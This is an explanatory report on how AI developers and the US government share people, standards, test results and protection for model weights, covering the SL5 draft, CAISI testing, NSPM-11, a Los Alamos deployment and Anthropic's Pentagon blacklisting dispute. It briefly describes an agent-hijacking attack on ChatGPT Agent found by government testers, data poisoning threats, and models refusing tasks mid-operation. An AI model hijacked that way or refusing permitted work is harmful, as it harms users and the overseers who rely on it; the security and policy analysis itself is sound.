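No frontier developer is known to have adopted government security practice in full. Companies and agencies have instead exchanged people, drafted common rules, traded warnings and test results, and in one case installed a company's model at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Hardly anyone has measured whether these attempts made theft or sabotage harder.

### Exchanging people

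A company can acquire some of the government's habits by hiring people who have them. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA until that February, to its board and its safety and security committee. CNBC reported that AI companies hired more former officials in 2026.

As a former head of the NSA, Nakasone knows what a foreign intelligence service can do, and OpenAI's other directors may find it hard to refuse him a larger security budget. But directors depend on managers to tell them about problems. Two years after his appointment, a warning that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet did not even get from one team to another. OpenAI does not appear to have said which of its security decisions he influenced, so outsiders can't judge his effect.

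The Army has tried the exchange in the other direction, bringing people from industry into the military. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army part-time on adopting commercial technology. This may help the Army buy and use software, but it does little to protect model weights.

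Critics saw a conflict of interest. Palantir already sold software to the Army, and within days of Weil's commission the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The Army said it would keep the four from sharing information with their employers and from working on projects that could profit them. Such a rule can keep an officer out of a contract meeting, but he will still know what the Army needs when he next plans a product. Officials who move to companies raise a similar worry, because an official who hopes for a job at an AI developer has a reason to treat it leniently.

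Edward Snowden objected to Nakasone for a different reason: he feared that OpenAI would help with surveillance. He called the appointment a betrayal of the public's rights and told people not to trust the company. OpenAI's customers type private matters into its products, so even a groundless suspicion could cost it business.

### A classified building without the government

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed attempt to adapt government rules to AI companies. Members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wrote it. They describe a technical track of 100 people from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies, and a separate group of senior security executives. An apparently older page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, puts the total at about 50 participants.

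The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, but says they do not necessarily endorse everything in it. The acknowledgments show that the right people took part in the discussion. They do not commit any company to following the result.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding that they need to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. A company can change a password rule quickly, but if it discovers in 2028 that its building has unsuitable walls, it will probably miss the target date.

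The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53. It takes 43 controls from ten of the catalogue's families, quotes the government's text for each, and adds what an AI company should do differently. A company that already follows the catalogue can see at once what is new. Later versions are supposed to add the many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs, building on the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

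The physical rules come from the government's standards for rooms where officials handle its most closely held intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that blocks sound and stray radio signals. The rooms normally have no windows, and staff enter through a pair of interlocking doors that admit only authorised people. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is lying open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it away.

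The company takes over the jobs that the government does in a real classified building.

| | Classified building | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Classified information | Model weights and other secrets that the company selects |
| Who may enter without an escort | People with the right government clearance | Staff at the highest of five company vetting levels, with at least two present at all times |
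| Who approves the building | The government | The company's chief security officer or site security manager |

To be vetted, staff fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, which the company checks against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. For the top two levels, it also interviews candidates and their references. The company repeats the screening for everyone, every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level upwards, employees must report foreign contacts. The most trusted staff also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

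The draft makes larger changes where AI work differs from office work with secret documents. It puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that run only software the company has tested and signed. The engineer's profiler could run there after testing, but she couldn't sit at a terminal inside the enclave and try out different settings. The draft keeps some of the start-up's freedom to experiment on the wider SL5 network, which has no connection to the outside world. She could experiment more freely there, and an AI model could write and run its own experiments, as long as they stayed in a confined environment.

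Each enclave has an egress limit built into its hardware, and staff must carry anything larger on an encrypted drive. A courier who delivers a terabyte of weights in a day is about 93 times as fast as a connection of one megabit per second. This arrangement works well for moving a finished model but badly for training one model in several data centres at once, because the machines have to exchange results constantly. According to the draft itself, such training may prove impossible under its rules, which could be a serious problem for a company whose largest models need more power than one site can supply.

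Other requirements depend on technology that nobody can yet buy. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even after an intruder has taken control of the computer they are installed in. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on that computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks. A developer has to persuade chipmakers to add the features years before it needs them. The draft also calls for screening all outside data for hidden attempts to corrupt a model, but says no known method is good enough against a capable attacker.

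The paper questions whether the arrangement in the last row of the table, in which a company approves its own building, provides "meaningful security assurance" compared with approval by the government. A chief security officer who refuses to approve a building may delay a model that the chief executive badly wants to train. Even the assessors of Microsoft's GCC High, who worked for other firms, had an awkward relationship with the company paying them.

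Government approval would not prove that a facility is secure either, since the CIA accredited the network from which it lost its hacking tools. It would be more convincing to have an outside team try to break in and publish whether it succeeded than to have approval from the government or the company. The draft requires companies to test whether data can escape, but nobody has yet built an SL5 facility where they could run the test.

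The task force may also be late. The draft's main example is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, and the draft cites OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology says on its page that SL5 will probably arrive after such automation unless something changes. A laboratory might then have its most valuable model a year before it had adequate security to protect it.

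### Sharing warnings and test results

Written rules go out of date as attackers learn, so companies also need to hear about new methods of attack. The NSA set up an AI Security Center for this purpose in 2023, while Nakasone was still the agency's director. In April 2024 the centre and partner agencies published guidance on how to run AI systems securely. Mitch and colleagues list this guidance, along with SP 800-53 and RAND's report on weights, among the standards that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on. This shows that companies read the government's advice, but not how closely they follow it.

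Companies have also agreed to warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers weaknesses in AI systems, threats against them, and worrying abilities that a company discovers in a model. The members have good reason to cooperate, because an intruder who finds a method that works on one will probably try it on the others, but each must be willing to admit a weakness to its competitors.

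The Forum does not publish how many warnings its members exchange or what they do with them. An agreement among the largest developers also does not automatically cover the smaller companies whose software and data they all depend on. Hugging Face, for example, was not among the six signatories, and OpenAI's staff learned of Hugging Face's breach from a public notice.

The most active exchange between companies and the government takes place through CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that evaluators can examine a model before its public release and continue testing it afterwards. The companies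 often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide.

The agreements now allow testing in classified settings, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* also reports. Experts from several agencies can take part through a joint group called the TRAINS Taskforce. Classified settings matter because the right answer to a dangerous question may be secret, and an evaluator checking whether a model can solve a weapons design problem needs somewhere to compare its answer with the real one.

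CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, but that count does not show whether anyone became safer. A single case from 2025 provides better evidence. In September of that year, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent could have controlled the computer during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The government contributed skill in attacking systems and the company contributed a quick repair, which is roughly what each tradition does best.

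However, the flaws were in a product, and most of CAISI's published work concerns what models can do, not how well developers guard the weights. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

The NSA has since taken a larger part in testing new models through a voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026. In August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were participating.

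### An offer of help

The US government came closest to offering direct protection on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which government teams attack a company's systems, help with vetting staff, and better security for data centres. Agencies may also support research that companies can't do alone.

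Much of this is help that a company can't buy, such as practice defending against an attacker as capable as the NSA before a real attack. The memorandum also mentions technical support like that given to defence contractors, which suggests that officials could extend an existing service.

The memorandum requires agencies to form partnerships but leaves the number to them, and each kind of help is only something that a partnership "may include". The work also depends on funding from Congress. In the same 120 days, officials had to write baseline security practices for the AI that defence and intelligence agencies use, and standard methods for testing it. They also had to begin creating a reserve of AI experts from outside the government, which could bring many more conflicts of interest like those in Detachment 201.

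The 120 days ended on 3 October. The agencies do not appear to have published a list of partnerships, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has received help with vetting or had a government team attack its defences. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use a list of the companies that asked for help to find the weakest. But the agencies could publish the number of exercises and how often the government teams got in, without naming the companies.

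NSPM-11 offers AI developers help against Chinese spies, but it also threatens their federal contracts. It requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions lasting up to a year. A developer that wants the help therefore has to consider what else the same officials may ask of it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that companies were proposing ideas to the administration that would keep them receiving federal contracts.

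### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The government and OpenAI have put a commercial model under government protection at Los Alamos. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory, for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Later that year, people carried the model's weights to Los Alamos on physical media, and the model began running on a classified network.

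The arrangement let the scientists use the model on secret problems without sending any secrets to OpenAI, and let OpenAI supply it without building a classified data centre. Everyone who used the machine already had a clearance, and the site already had guards, fences and an isolated network. Under the SL5 draft, companies would create similar conditions for themselves.

It was also much easier than protecting a whole company. Los Alamos received a finished model and needed only to run it, whereas OpenAI's researchers have to change their models constantly and compare many versions. A laboratory can check every user because it has a limited number of scientists, which isn't possible for a product with hundreds of millions of customers. Each new version also has to reach the isolated machine by the same slow route.

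Sending the weights to Los Alamos also created another copy. If the laboratory guards its copy better than OpenAI guards the original, a thief would target OpenAI instead, so the original is no safer than before. There are no public figures on how much work the scientists did with the model or on any attempts to reach it. The deployment shows that a frontier model can run in a classified setting, but offers little guidance on how to develop one there.

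### RAND's four options

All these attempts are voluntary, at least for companies that don't sell to the government. Mitch and colleagues compared the voluntary approach with three stronger ones. They rated each for how much security it would achieve, how likely companies would be to comply, and how little it would burden the industry. The table reverses the last rating, so "heavy" means a large burden.

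| Option | Who would run it | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | The General Services Administration, through an extension of FedRAMP | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by the industry | A consortium of companies and other interested groups | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
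| Self-regulation with government help | Each company for itself | Low | Low | Light |

Under the strictest option, every developer of a high-risk model would have to register it and submit a security plan. Inspectors would visit, government teams would try to break in, and the institute could fine a company or suspend its operations. The federal-use option would apply similar pressure only to companies that want to sell to the government. Under industry certification, outside auditors would check the consortium's members, and the consortium could publicly withdraw a member's certificate.

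The ratings are judgements about designs that nobody has built. Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025, and studied existing American rules for protecting dangerous or sensitive things. They write that they compared seven sets of rules, but their table lists eight, which cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, contractors with classified information, contractors with other sensitive defence information, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They caution that some features of these rules came from political bargaining and are not best practice.

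Two of these precedents complicate the ratings. The chemical programme had legal force until Congress let its authority expire in July 2023, and a strict AI law could also lapse. The payment-card rules come from the industry, but shops take them seriously because the card companies can penalise a shop or stop it from accepting cards. An AI certificate could have similar force if data-centre owners, insurers or large customers refused to deal with a developer that lacked one. RAND assumes that fear of a bad reputation would be the main incentive, which is probably why it rates industry certification so low.

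Present policy is closest to the option that RAND rates lowest for both security and compliance. The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord would bring it closer to industry certification. The SL5 standard would too, if someone outside the company checked the results. Mitch and colleagues say the choice depends mainly on how dangerous one thinks frontier AI could become.

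Under the federal-use option, the government can set conditions only for a company that still wants to be its supplier, and it loses that influence when it drives the company away.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon drove Anthropic away in 2026 in a dispute over how the military could use the company's model Claude. The dispute wasn't about stolen weights, but it tests whether a company can safely depend on government help.

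According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, Anthropic and the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but their talks broke down that September over putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted the model available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court petition that it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and said the company was not trying to make operational decisions for the military.

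In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Officials had traditionally used this label against suppliers connected with foreign adversaries. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the whole federal government. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

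Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Since the Pentagon needs only one valid designation, contractors still have to keep Claude out of their defence work.

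The Pentagon argues that it can't rely on a tool whose maker may decide what the tool will refuse to do, and the appeals court accepted this. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to prevent national-security work. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law concerned what the company did, whatever its motives.

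This concern has some merit, because an officer who discovers in the middle of an operation that the software refuses an order is in serious trouble, even if the refusal is principled. But the Pentagon could have protected itself by buying a different model. It went further and prevented its contractors from using Claude in defence work.

The technical evidence for the risk was also fairly weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited tasks the model had supposedly refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. An isolated installation like the one at Los Alamos would prevent unwanted updates, but it wouldn't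 remove a refusal the developer had already trained into the model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for honestly and openly enforcing restrictions on its product. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 13 October petition for a rehearing, saying the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could be used against every government contractor. It also said the Pentagon had skipped the required procedure and was punishing the company for its statements about AI safety.

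A week after the petition, the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported Anthropic (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump took the Pentagon's side in November. On 18 November the administration asked the full court to refuse the rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, which says the ruling may let officials use the law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs.

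The case gives companies a reason to be careful about the help NSPM-11 offers. A developer that lets a Pentagon team attack its network will show that team its worst weaknesses, and the secretary who oversees the team can also blacklist the developer. Working with CAISI poses a similar problem because it is part of the Commerce Department, which put export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June.

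There is no sign that either department has misused information that a company shared for security purposes. The appeals court did rely partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, but the company had never hidden them. Anthropic has also kept cooperating with the government, and signed the White House accord four days after losing the appeal. Still, a cautious lawyer might now advise a client to accept the government's warnings and reveal as little as possible in return.

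The government could reduce this fear by separating the officials who help AI companies from those who buy from them and punish them. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing the lessons on to the aviation regulator. AI companies might be more candid with a body that awarded no contracts and was forbidden to share their weaknesses with the officials who award them. NSPM-11 instead gives the work of helping companies to the Pentagon, the NSA (which is part of the Pentagon), the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence.
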